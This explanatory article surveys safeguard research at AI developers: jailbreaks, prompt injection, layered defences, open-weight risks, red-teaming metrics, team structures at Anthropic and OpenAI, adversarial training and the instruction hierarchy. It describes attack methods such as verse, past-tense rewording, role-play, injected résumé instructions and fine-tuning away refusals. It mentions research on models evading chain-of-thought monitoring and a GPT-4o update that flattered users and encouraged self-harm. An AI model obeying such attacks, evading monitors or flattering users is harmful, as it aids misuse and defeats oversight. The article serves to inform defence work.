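# Safeguard research at AI developers: jailbreak-resistant training, red-teaming and outside evaluation

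## What are jailbreaks, safeguards and red-teaming?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, can explain and plan across most subjects, including some that could help a person build a weapon or break into a network. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help: training, filters, rules on who may use the model, monitoring, or closing accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, or a client's, to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. Developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, employ people to build safeguards, look for jailbreaks and red-team their systems, and government institutes and independent firms also test the safeguards.

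### Why a helpful model holds dangerous knowledge

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next fragment of text in a collection of trillions of fragments. The collection includes virology papers, chemistry lessons and discussions of software flaws. Some developers filter such material out beforehand, but *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the industry association Frontier Model Forum, gives two reasons why filtering is not enough. First, much of the knowledge is dual-use. The data on pathogens that lets a model help with vaccine development could also help someone modify a pathogen, and removing all of it would make the model far less useful to doctors and scientists. Second, a model can combine harmless knowledge, such as general chemistry and unrelated optimisation techniques, into a dangerous capability.

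After pretraining alone, a model may answer a dangerous question as readily as any other. Developers then train it to refuse, first by showing it examples of requests it should decline and then through reinforcement learning. Human raters, or other models working from written principles, score its answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these methods change the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. The trained model still has the knowledge to answer dangerous questions, but it tends to decline requests that resemble those in its training examples.

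That tendency can fail when a request does not resemble the training examples. Chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research for policymakers. Researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing their requests as verse, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. *Explained*, a newspaper primer by Kumari, says that developers train a model to follow instructions and also to refuse some of them, and that a jailbreak exploits the conflict between these aims, for example by presenting the request as role-play. Training a model more heavily to refuse may also make it decline ordinary medical questions.

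The evidence so far suggests that greater capability alone does little to help models resist jailbreaks, although some researchers expected more capable models to see through disguised requests without special effort. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compared models' scores on a general capability test with their resistance in an attack competition. It reported an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Xander Davies, whose team at the UK government's AI Security Institute routinely attacks models, attributes most of the recent improvement in resistance to deliberate investment by the companies.

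### From a single lapse to a universal jailbreak

Some failures are much more useful to an attacker than others. In a one-off lapse, a model produces something toxic or reveals a single dangerous fact, and the same prompt may not work again. A narrow jailbreak is repeatable but works only on one question or one kind of target. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Davies likens it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model.

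Testers define a "universal" jailbreak in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines it as a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of categories of harmful request, and the Institute's testers had found one in every system they examined. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters trained from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a fixed list. A technique that got answers to every question about chemical weapons but none about hacking could pass Anthropic's test and fail a broader one. The Frontier Model Forum has since drafted a rating scale for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a technique scores zero for scope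 if it works on one specific action or target, and three if it works on at least two unrelated categories of attack without redesign.

Universality matters most for projects with many steps, such as making a weapon or carrying out a long intrusion into a network. Suppose a project needs answers to forty questions, and each question needs its own narrow jailbreak that takes three hours to find. The attacker would need 120 hours, and every failed attempt would give the developer another chance to notice. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker searches only once. Accuracy matters too. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow it, so one bad answer early in the sequence may ruin the rest.

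This also explains a confusion that Davies describes, in which a developer reports that a new model strongly resists jailbreaks, and people soon post toxic outputs from it on social media. The developer's report can still be accurate, because companies focus on a small set of the most serious misuse requests.

### When the attacker is a third party

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary, while in prompt injection someone else hides instructions in a web page, file, email or tool result to make the model act against its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the method to phishing and attributes the problem to the shift from conversations between one person and one model to products that bring in content from many sources. For instance, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a résumé for the employer's screening assistant to rate the applicant highly.

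Such an instruction need not be dangerous in itself. "Forward this message" is an ordinary request when it comes from the user, so training a model to refuse requests on dangerous subjects gives little protection here. The defence has to depend on where the instruction came from. OpenAI says it trains its models to separate trusted from untrusted instructions and limits what they can do alone, for example by having them ask the user to confirm before sending an email or completing a purchase.

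Security researchers call a prompt injection direct if the text enters through the prompt itself, and indirect if it enters through outside material that the model processes. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* notes that the end user is the attacker in a direct injection, which makes it hard to tell from a jailbreak. Published statistics sometimes mix the two. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes prompt injection as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, a definition broad enough to include jailbreaks. A falling prompt injection rate under that definition is therefore weak evidence about how an assistant handles a hostile web page.

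### One request through the layers

Suppose a user of a chat service asks how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. The model runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can place safeguards at several points along the request's path.

Access rules are the first safeguard. A developer may verify users' identities, release a new model to small groups before the public, or reserve a version with fewer restrictions on pathogen questions for verified medical researchers. This user has an ordinary account, so they get the standard version.

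The next safeguard is the input check, which usually relies on a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that detects harmful text and can block it. A developer can set one up quickly by instructing an existing language model to label harmful text. A classifier trained for the purpose takes longer to build but costs less to run on heavy traffic. A probe costs even less. It is a very simple classifier that works on the main model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers in its computation, instead of on text. An input check should stop the pathogen question when a user asks it bluntly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that input checks do worse when a user splits a project into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts.

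If the user has disguised the question well enough to pass, the model may still refuse because of its training. If it answers, an output check scores the answer. Some systems do this while the model is still producing the answer and can cut it off partway. The output check is useful because a disguised question can still lead to a plainly dangerous answer. Attackers have responded by getting the model to encode its answers.

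Monitoring continues after the conversation ends. Automated systems search the logs for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, and human reviewers examine the ambiguous cases. Human review is slow, and many users would rather the company did not keep their conversations at all. Based on what the reviewers find, the company can ban the user or, in severe cases, go to the police. The Spokesman-Review reports that Anthropic discovered through such monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies, so the earlier layers of safeguards had evidently not stopped them.

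Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues draw it as slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one harmful request in a thousand passes all three. But the misses may be related, because a cipher or an unusual language may weaken the input check, the refusal training and the output check together. If every request that gets past the first layer also gets past the other two, one in ten still gets through. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that bypassing one layer "doesn't bypass the others". This is more plausible for layers that rely on different evidence, such as the text of one answer and an account's history over a month, than for layers trained on similar examples.

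### What survives when the weights are public

Most of these layers of safeguards work only when the developer runs the model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it on their own hardware without those layers. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and, since August 2025, OpenAI publish the weights of some of their recent models. Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely, and let people adapt it to neglected languages or use it without sending private data to a company.

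*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards that are lost when a developer releases a model's weights. Users can easily switch off the input and output filters. Nobody checks accounts or keeps logs, unless a user reaches the model through a hosting company that adds its own controls. The developer also can't withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

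A model keeps its refusal training when its weights are released, but a user can undo that training by fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training. Sometimes a few dozen harmful examples are enough, according to the Frontier Model Forum. "Unlearning", a family of training methods meant to suppress a dangerous capability after pretraining, is only slightly harder to undo. Bengio and colleagues cite work that reversed it with fewer than 100 examples. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone can remove any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious.

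The most durable safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later. One method described by Casper and colleagues used less than 1% of the training run's computing power, though it also removed many harmless documents. However, another team found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, and the approach seems to work for whole fields of science but not for niche topics or simple behaviours such as toxicity. A determined user can also supply the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

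Open-weight models also put closed models at risk, because attackers can use them to look for flaws in similar closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a capability that one company protects with six layers of safeguards could be available in an open-weight model with almost none of them about a year later.

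### Counting successes and mistakes

Red-teamers may be the developer's own staff, hired specialists, academics with special access, or members of the public who are paid for reporting flaws through a bounty programme. In automated red-teaming, a model or an algorithm generates and refines the attacks. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, so that the results are more likely to overstate the risk than understate it.

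The most common result is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of targets, on which the attack works. A tester might try ten disguised versions of each of 20 forbidden questions, for a total of 200 attempts. If ten attempts succeed, across eight different questions, the attack success rate is 5% counted by attempts and 40% counted by questions. Both numbers are correct, and a developer and a critic could each quote the one they prefer. In the figures that Bengio and colleagues collected from developers, attackers had ten attempts and still succeeded about half the time.

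A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. When the model declines a harmless request, the usual term is over-refusal. Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a low false positive rate can mean blocking many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter catches 95 of those but wrongly blocks one in 200 harmless requests. The filter then blocks about 5,000 harmless requests a day to stop 95 dangerous ones. An attack success rate means little without the false positive rate, since a filter that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

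The harm that a missed attack could do has grown quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to a few organisations because of how quickly it could find software vulnerabilities.

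## Who does this research inside the developers?

Developers often divide safeguard work between researchers and an operational team. The researchers spend months looking for new attacks and defences, and hand over the ones that work. The operational team keeps the classifiers working on live traffic, enforces the rules for users and closes accounts. Most public knowledge of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide this work comes from the companies' announcements and job advertisements. A job advertisement shows how a company plans to organise the work, but not whether it filled the job or how well the arrangement functions.

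### Anthropic's research team and its neighbours

Anthropic announced its Safeguards Research Team in 2025, after publishing the Constitutional Classifiers work. The team was to work on jailbreak resistance, automated red-teaming, and monitoring for both misuse by users and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Mrinank Sharma led the team. Its other original members were Scott Goodfriend, Erik Jones, Taesung Lee, Euan Ong, Alwin Peng, Ted Sumers, Meg Tong, Jerry Wei and Giulio Zhou.

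The researchers were to work closely with Safeguards, a larger organisation inside Anthropic that builds the deployment infrastructure, implements safety mechanisms and maintains the policies for users. Anthropic expected the researchers to learn quickly whether their defences worked, and to gain experience of putting them into production. The head of the operational team wrote in a recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, that his team builds the classifiers and probes that check every turn of a conversation with Claude Opus. He called this a hard modelling problem, because a request from a legitimate security tester can look just like one from a criminal. The team therefore combines the prompt, the answer and what it knows about the account.

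Job postings show several teams sharing the original remit. According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Robustness*, a Robustness team works on jailbreaks, automated red-teaming, monitoring and threat modelling. The team belongs to both Alignment Science, which studies risks from powerful future models, and the broader safeguards organisation. One of its sample projects is to train language models to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques and see how well they succeed. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists "Safeguards Research" as one of that group's seven areas of work, alongside others such as model welfare. Neither posting is dated, so it is unclear whether Robustness is a separate team or another name for the one announced in 2025.

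In April 2026 Anthropic advertised a job in a new group, Safeguards Labs (*Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*). This group belongs more clearly to the operational side. Its researchers look for new ways to detect misuse, identify malicious accounts and strengthen the model's own refusals, and they pass successful prototypes to the teams that run the production systems. Anthropic planned to hire about three researchers for every software engineer and to let each researcher decide when to hand over or abandon an idea.

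The teams that run the safeguards also do some research. Engineers on the Safeguards ML team build classifiers, watch for attacks that span many conversations and develop defences against prompt injection. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) also lists research on automated red-teaming and adversarial robustness among their duties. This work overlaps heavily with the Robustness team's list.

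Anthropic also has more than one kind of red-teamer. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) describes a job in the Trust and Safety department attacking products as a criminal would, for instance by combining payment fraud, fake accounts and a flaw in a product feature. The Frontier Red Team mostly studies the capabilities of models. As Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains, its researchers stress-test models to find out what they can do, especially in cybersecurity and national security, and prototype defences against the risks they find. Their results help to show which capabilities need guarding, while the safeguards teams study whether an attacker can reach those capabilities.

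### Departures and borrowed staff

Sharma announced his resignation on X on 9 February 2026 (NDTV, 2026). *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprinted his letter to colleagues in full. In it, Sharma wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic. He listed work including research on why AI systems flatter their users, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that he had helped put into production, and one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

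He also wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI and bioweapons were only a part. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society. Within the organisation, he wrote, "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no example and did not connect the pressure to any product, release or safeguard, so the letter is not evidence of whether Anthropic's safeguards were weak or strong. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) attributed the remark about pressure to the safety team, but in the letter it concerns the whole organisation. Sharma said he wanted to write and hoped to take a poetry degree.

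Hawley also reported that Dylan Scandinaro, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, had moved to OpenAI that month as its head of preparedness.

In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving people, at least temporarily, from various teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It did not give the original number.

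Anthropic disclosed a larger reassignment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The effort began in early April and was mostly over by early summer, so it did not begin as a response to that summer's security incidents. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their earlier work.

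The 150 engineers did not go to safeguards in the sense used here, and Anthropic gave no number for the researchers who did. The staff transfers before Fable 5 fell within the same months, so the two announcements may partly describe the same people. The announcements show that Anthropic can enlarge its safeguards staff quickly when its leaders decide to, by taking people away from building models and products, but they don't show how many stayed.

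### OpenAI's division of labour

OpenAI's February 2026 job advertisement *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming* places the role in the Preparedness team, which identifies and tracks catastrophic risks from frontier models. Preparedness is part of Safety Systems, the organisation that builds OpenAI's evaluations and safeguards.

The person hired would lead the technical work on systems that search continuously for weaknesses. OpenAI wanted them to begin with three problems:

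- finding jailbreaks that get past its cyber and biology classifiers;
- measuring the most help a model could feasibly give someone planning a biological attack;
- testing whether a model can evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer.

Only the first of these is jailbreak research in the ordinary sense. A red-teamer working on the biology problem wants to know how bad a successful jailbreak would be, which helps determine how much protection the model needs. Researchers working on the chain-of-thought problem treat the model itself as the possible adversary.

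The red-teaming lead would work with teams for cyber, biology and loss of control (the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system), which help to choose the targets and make sure fixes are made. The lead would also work with a Classifiers team, which turns successful attacks into training data and tests. OpenAI has organised much of this work around particular dangers, with red-teaming and classifiers as services that the teams for each danger can use, while Anthropic's postings mostly define teams by method or by distance from the product. OpenAI's structure makes it easier to tell who is responsible for a danger such as biological misuse, but the teams have to coordinate when a jailbreak works across all subjects.

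The companies' research on safeguards is connected. The head of Anthropic's Safeguards team previously worked on similar problems at Google DeepMind, and he recalled that Anthropic's practices influenced him there. Amazon's researchers have tested Anthropic's safeguards and found a way past them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are also working with Anthropic on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

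### From a threat model to a release decision

Both companies' postings describe parts of the same cycle. It starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might attack, what they want and how the model could help them. In biology, the attacker might be a small group with basic technical training. Red-teamers use the threat model to decide what would count as a success. Reliable guidance through a difficult stage of making a weapon would count, whereas a fact from a school textbook would not matter much.

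Red-teamers then attack with that aim, and engineers turn the successful attacks into training data. A classifier trained on a single jailbreak might learn to recognise its wording and miss the same trick in other words, so engineers need many variations. Anthropic's Safeguards ML engineers build pipelines that produce artificial examples to train classifiers.

Safeguards Labs tests prototype classifiers on stored usage data, then on a fraction of live traffic, before they reach every user. Stored conversations can show whether a prototype would have caught known abuse, while live traffic better shows how often it interrupts people doing nothing wrong, including people whose habits have changed since those conversations took place.

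Then the red-teamers attack again. They need new attacks, since a classifier should do well on the ones it learned from. The tests also need work. Anthropic advertised for an *Applied Safety Research Engineer, Safeguards* to make its safety evaluations reflect real use instead of artificial benchmarks. After the retest, someone has to decide whether to release the model, delay it or restrict who can use it.

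Fable 5 went through most of this cycle publicly in about three weeks. Shortly after the June release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic then trained a new classifier against the technique. It reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. The decision to restore access was not entirely Anthropic's, and the company did so on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

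### How safety frameworks set the targets

There is always another jailbreak to try, so a research team needs some way to decide how much resistance is enough. It relies partly on the developer's safety framework, a policy stating what protections the developer will apply as its models become more capable.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links protections to what a model can do. When a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage, Anthropic applies a set of protections called ASL-3. It first did so for Claude Opus 4. According to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of goals under the policy, ASL-3 requires safeguards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" and continuing checks for jailbreaks through red-teaming, bounty programmes and intelligence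 about real attackers. If models become able to help expert-backed teams cause far worse damage than past catastrophes of this kind, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least this strong to more uses of its models.

Anthropic sets its researchers a minimum standard of robustness by comparison with an earlier system, without specifying a maximum attack success rate. It also warns that it cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, which is honest given how attackers adapt. An outsider would therefore struggle to show that Anthropic had missed its standard.

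One of the Roadmap's more specific goals, set in February 2026, was for Anthropic to be able, by January 2027, to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. The goal concerned classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it. In October the company declared the goal met. Its automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers.

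The human submissions made this a fairly demanding test. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and it reported results only for the biological weapons classifiers. Success also means that Anthropic got better at breaking its own classifiers, which should help it improve them but doesn't measure how well they now resist attack.

Anthropic can also change its goals. In May 2026 it decided not to set a new goal for how long it keeps user data, though it said a major project on the subject would continue. It also postponed a security research project by more than four months to put people on more urgent security work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the current policy is a plan and not a set of commitments, because the company can revise it whenever it likes. He still expected the policy to have some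 influence on Anthropic's actions. The postponement fits his reading, though Anthropic did have to explain the change publicly under the Roadmap.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which guides the team that was hiring the red-teaming lead. The job advertisement applies the framework by setting a priority rather than a threshold. The lead should look for the weaknesses that matter most and existing work covers least, and should turn down work that would do little to reduce expected harm.

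### Separate researchers or embedded ones

Anthropic does some of its jailbreak research apart from the people who run the product and some alongside them, and there are arguments for each approach in its recent history.

The main argument for a separate team is that it has time for long, uncertain projects. Anthropic took about eight months to meet its automated red-teaming goal, which it had described at the start as a research problem whose progress would be hard to predict. Engineers who handle daily abuse reports would struggle to set aside that much time for a project that might fail. A separate team can also test more harshly, because people attacking a colleague's classifier have less reason to stop early than people who built it and want to ship it.

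Embedded researchers have better information because they see what real abusers try, which harmless users complain and what a classifier costs to run. They are also less likely to produce work that nobody uses. OpenAI evidently worries about this, since it asked for red-teaming results that are useful in practice and "not just interesting".

In the most serious lapses that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the company had protective methods but had not applied them everywhere. The quality of its research had little to do with these lapses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company's biological weapons classifiers were not running on a large body of conversations involving contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, so a better classifier would have made no difference to them. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that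 its effort to monitor its own use of AI agents had missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran. Someone in operations needs to know every place where a model runs and which safeguards are on there, and a separate research group is badly placed to do that job.

People also disagree about whether safety researchers should do this work at all. One commenter on the Safeguards head's recruiting post argued that preventing misuse of Anthropic's own service does much less to avert catastrophe than work on misalignment, because attackers can turn to other companies' models or to open-weight models, and Anthropic's defences may not spread to its competitors. The Safeguards head replied that companies copy one another's good practices and that Anthropic intended to keep publishing its safeguards research. Another commenter thought the best reason to work on safeguards was that the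 methods might carry over to misaligned models. For example, a classifier that catches a user seeking help with a weapon might, with changes, catch a model that tries to do something harmful on its own.

If that is the main benefit, it makes sense to keep some of the researchers close to Alignment Science, as Anthropic has done with its Robustness team. If the main benefit is fewer successful attacks on Claude this year, more of them belong with the production teams. A mixture seems sensible, with separate researchers for long projects and a strong operational team responsible for coverage. But this rests on a few episodes at one company, and nobody outside can compare them with how Anthropic would have done under another arrangement.

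### What outsiders cannot see

The simplest gap in the public record is how many people do this work. Anthropic named ten people in 2025, including Sharma, but its later statements give only ratios and multiples. Doubling the staff on Fable 5's safeguards could have meant going from 10 people to 20 or from 100 to 200. Advertised salaries range from $350,000 to $850,000 a year at Safeguards Labs and from $295,000 to $445,000 for OpenAI's red-teaming lead. Both companies are evidently willing to pay for this work, but the salaries don't show how many people they employ to do it.

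Computing power matters as much as staff, because automated red-teaming and classifiers that check every turn of a conversation both use a great deal of it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That total covers the whole business and doesn't show how much went to safeguards. Anthropic has also promised the US government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, without giving an amount.

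It is even harder to know whether safeguards researchers can delay a release. In Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the power to veto a major advance in capabilities belongs to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. A safeguards lead could presumably raise an objection with any of them, but how often this has happened, and with what result, is not public. Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April 2026, and The Indian Express reported that it had postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. These cases show that its leaders will sometimes accept delays, but not that a research team could impose one.

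Some of the secrecy has a good reason. Anthropic removes parts of its Roadmap from the public version to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences, while employees, the board and the Trust can read the whole document. Details of how a classifier works could help someone trying to beat it, but the number of people who work on safeguards and the name of the person who can stop a release would help an attacker much less.

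## How is a model trained to resist attack?

Developers start with refusal training, and most other methods are meant to fix its weaknesses. Some add attacks to the training data, some change what the model is rewarded for, and some work on the model's internal activations instead of its words.

### Refusal training and its gaps

Refusal training uses examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for declining harmful requests and helping with the others. In both stages the model learns from examples, without a definition of harm, so it may pick up on features that just happen to accompany harm in those examples, such as blunt wording.

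In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two reasons why this training fails. One is the conflict that Kumari describes between following instructions and refusing them. The other, which they called mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more than safety training does. A model can therefore understand a request in a cipher or an odd format in which it never learned to refuse. They built attacks based on both ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming. For every request, at least one attack worked.

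An attack can be as simple as a change of tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but with 88% when up to 20 rewordings of each were tried, as graded by GPT-4. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, easily learned to resist the attack when past-tense refusals were included in its fine-tuning data, but someone had to discover the weakness before adding them.

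Refusal training also acts mostly on the opening of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda, Lyu and colleagues (2024) compared open-weight models before and after safety training and found the biggest differences in the first few tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Once a model has written a stock apology, the rest of the refusal tends to follow, but an attacker who gets it past those first words can draw out a harmful answer much more easily. The team then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on answers that begin harmfully and break off into a refusal. In tests where the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, the original model continued harmfully more than 40% of the time and the retrained model less than 5%.

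### Adversarial training

Adding past-tense examples after someone finds the past-tense attack is a slow, manual version of adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to resist. The standard formula comes from research on image recognition, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry, Makelov, Schmidt and colleagues:

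$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is the right response to it, and θ represents the model's weights. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to the input. L is the loss, a number that is large when the model responds badly. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed change that increases the loss the most. The outer part chooses the weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the training examples. In practice, the developer attacks the current model, updates the weights to resist the most successful attacks, and repeats.

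In a toy example, a model should refuse one harmful request. An attacker can word the request plainly, as role-play or in another language, and the developer must choose between two settings of the model's weights. The table gives the loss for each setting on these three wordings and on a fourth, verse, that the developer did not think of.

| | Plain | Role-play | Translation | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
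| Weights A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Weights B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Ordinary training on plain requests would favour A, whose loss on them is only 0.1. Adversarial training compares A's worst loss across the three allowed wordings, 2.0, with B's, 0.5, and so favours B. B does worse than A on verse, but this had no effect on the choice because verse was outside the allowed set.

For images, researchers can define precisely which changes an attacker may make. Madry and colleagues let the attacker change the brightness values of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 256. On a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary network was right 95% of the time without an attack and about 4% of the time under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 46% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87%.

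Language has no equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Developers want the training to cover every text that conveys the same harmful request, but nobody can list them all. A set that is too narrow leaves the model open to the attacks it omits, while one that is too broad includes harmless requests, which the model also learns to refuse. Searching for the worst case is also harder in text, because an algorithm can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace one word with another.

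One way around this is to have people search for attacks. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix, Chan and colleagues trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and paid contractors to find injuries that it missed. They then trained the classifier on those examples. Contractors could still find new ones, but the average time to find one rose from 13 minutes to 26 with a software tool that suggested changes, and from 20 to 44 without it.

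Algorithms search for attacks faster than people do, but training against the attacks they find can give narrower protection. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test of attacks and defences, along with a model trained against strings of text that an algorithm had optimised to break it. Attacks of that kind succeeded about a quarter as often on this model as on the next most resistant one. The training helped much less against attacks written in ordinary prose.

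Developers now use language models to produce more varied attacks. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and Google DeepMind has hardened Gemini against prompt injection in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a sensible check on whether the resistance extends beyond the training attacks. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI reports that Astra had high refusal rates on this set and did better than earlier models against a separate group of attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. OpenAI describes this second group as quite different from the attackers used in training, but it was derived from the company's own red-teaming and may miss some of the same kinds of attack as the training data.

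### The instruction hierarchy

To resist prompt injection, a model has to treat instructions differently according to their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes ranking the application developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text from tools and web pages last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones.

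To teach this, the researchers generated two kinds of examples. In the first, the instructions agree. The researchers split a request such as "write a short reply in French" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one. For example, an email in a user's inbox might tell the assistant to forward all the other emails. The target answer is what the model would have written without the hostile instruction. Both kinds are necessary because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to ignore the lower ranks altogether, and then it would not adapt to anything in a user's documents.

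The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared the result with a version that had ordinary training. Resistance to attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions improved by 63 percentage points. Resistance to jailbreaks also improved, by up to 34 points, even though the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. However, the new model was more likely to ignore or refuse some harmless instructions that resembled attacks.

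Other models learned the ranking less well. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on tasks where instructions of different rank conflicted, and every model did much worse than on the same tasks without a conflict. The best open-source model handled only 48% of the conflicts correctly. OpenAI recently reported a far higher figure for Astra, saying that the model resists 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-ranked instructions, on tests built with GPT-Red.

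Even a model that applied the ranking perfectly would still have weaknesses. A web page can mislead an assistant with a false price or a fake review without giving it any instructions. The ranking also gives no protection when the user is the attacker and the application's developer has said nothing about the subject. The model then has to rely on its refusal training.

### Reasoning over a written policy

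In deliberative alignment, OpenAI teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering, so the model doesn't have to guess the rules from examples, as it does in refusal training. Guan, Joglekar, Wallace and colleagues described the method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), and OpenAI used it for its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

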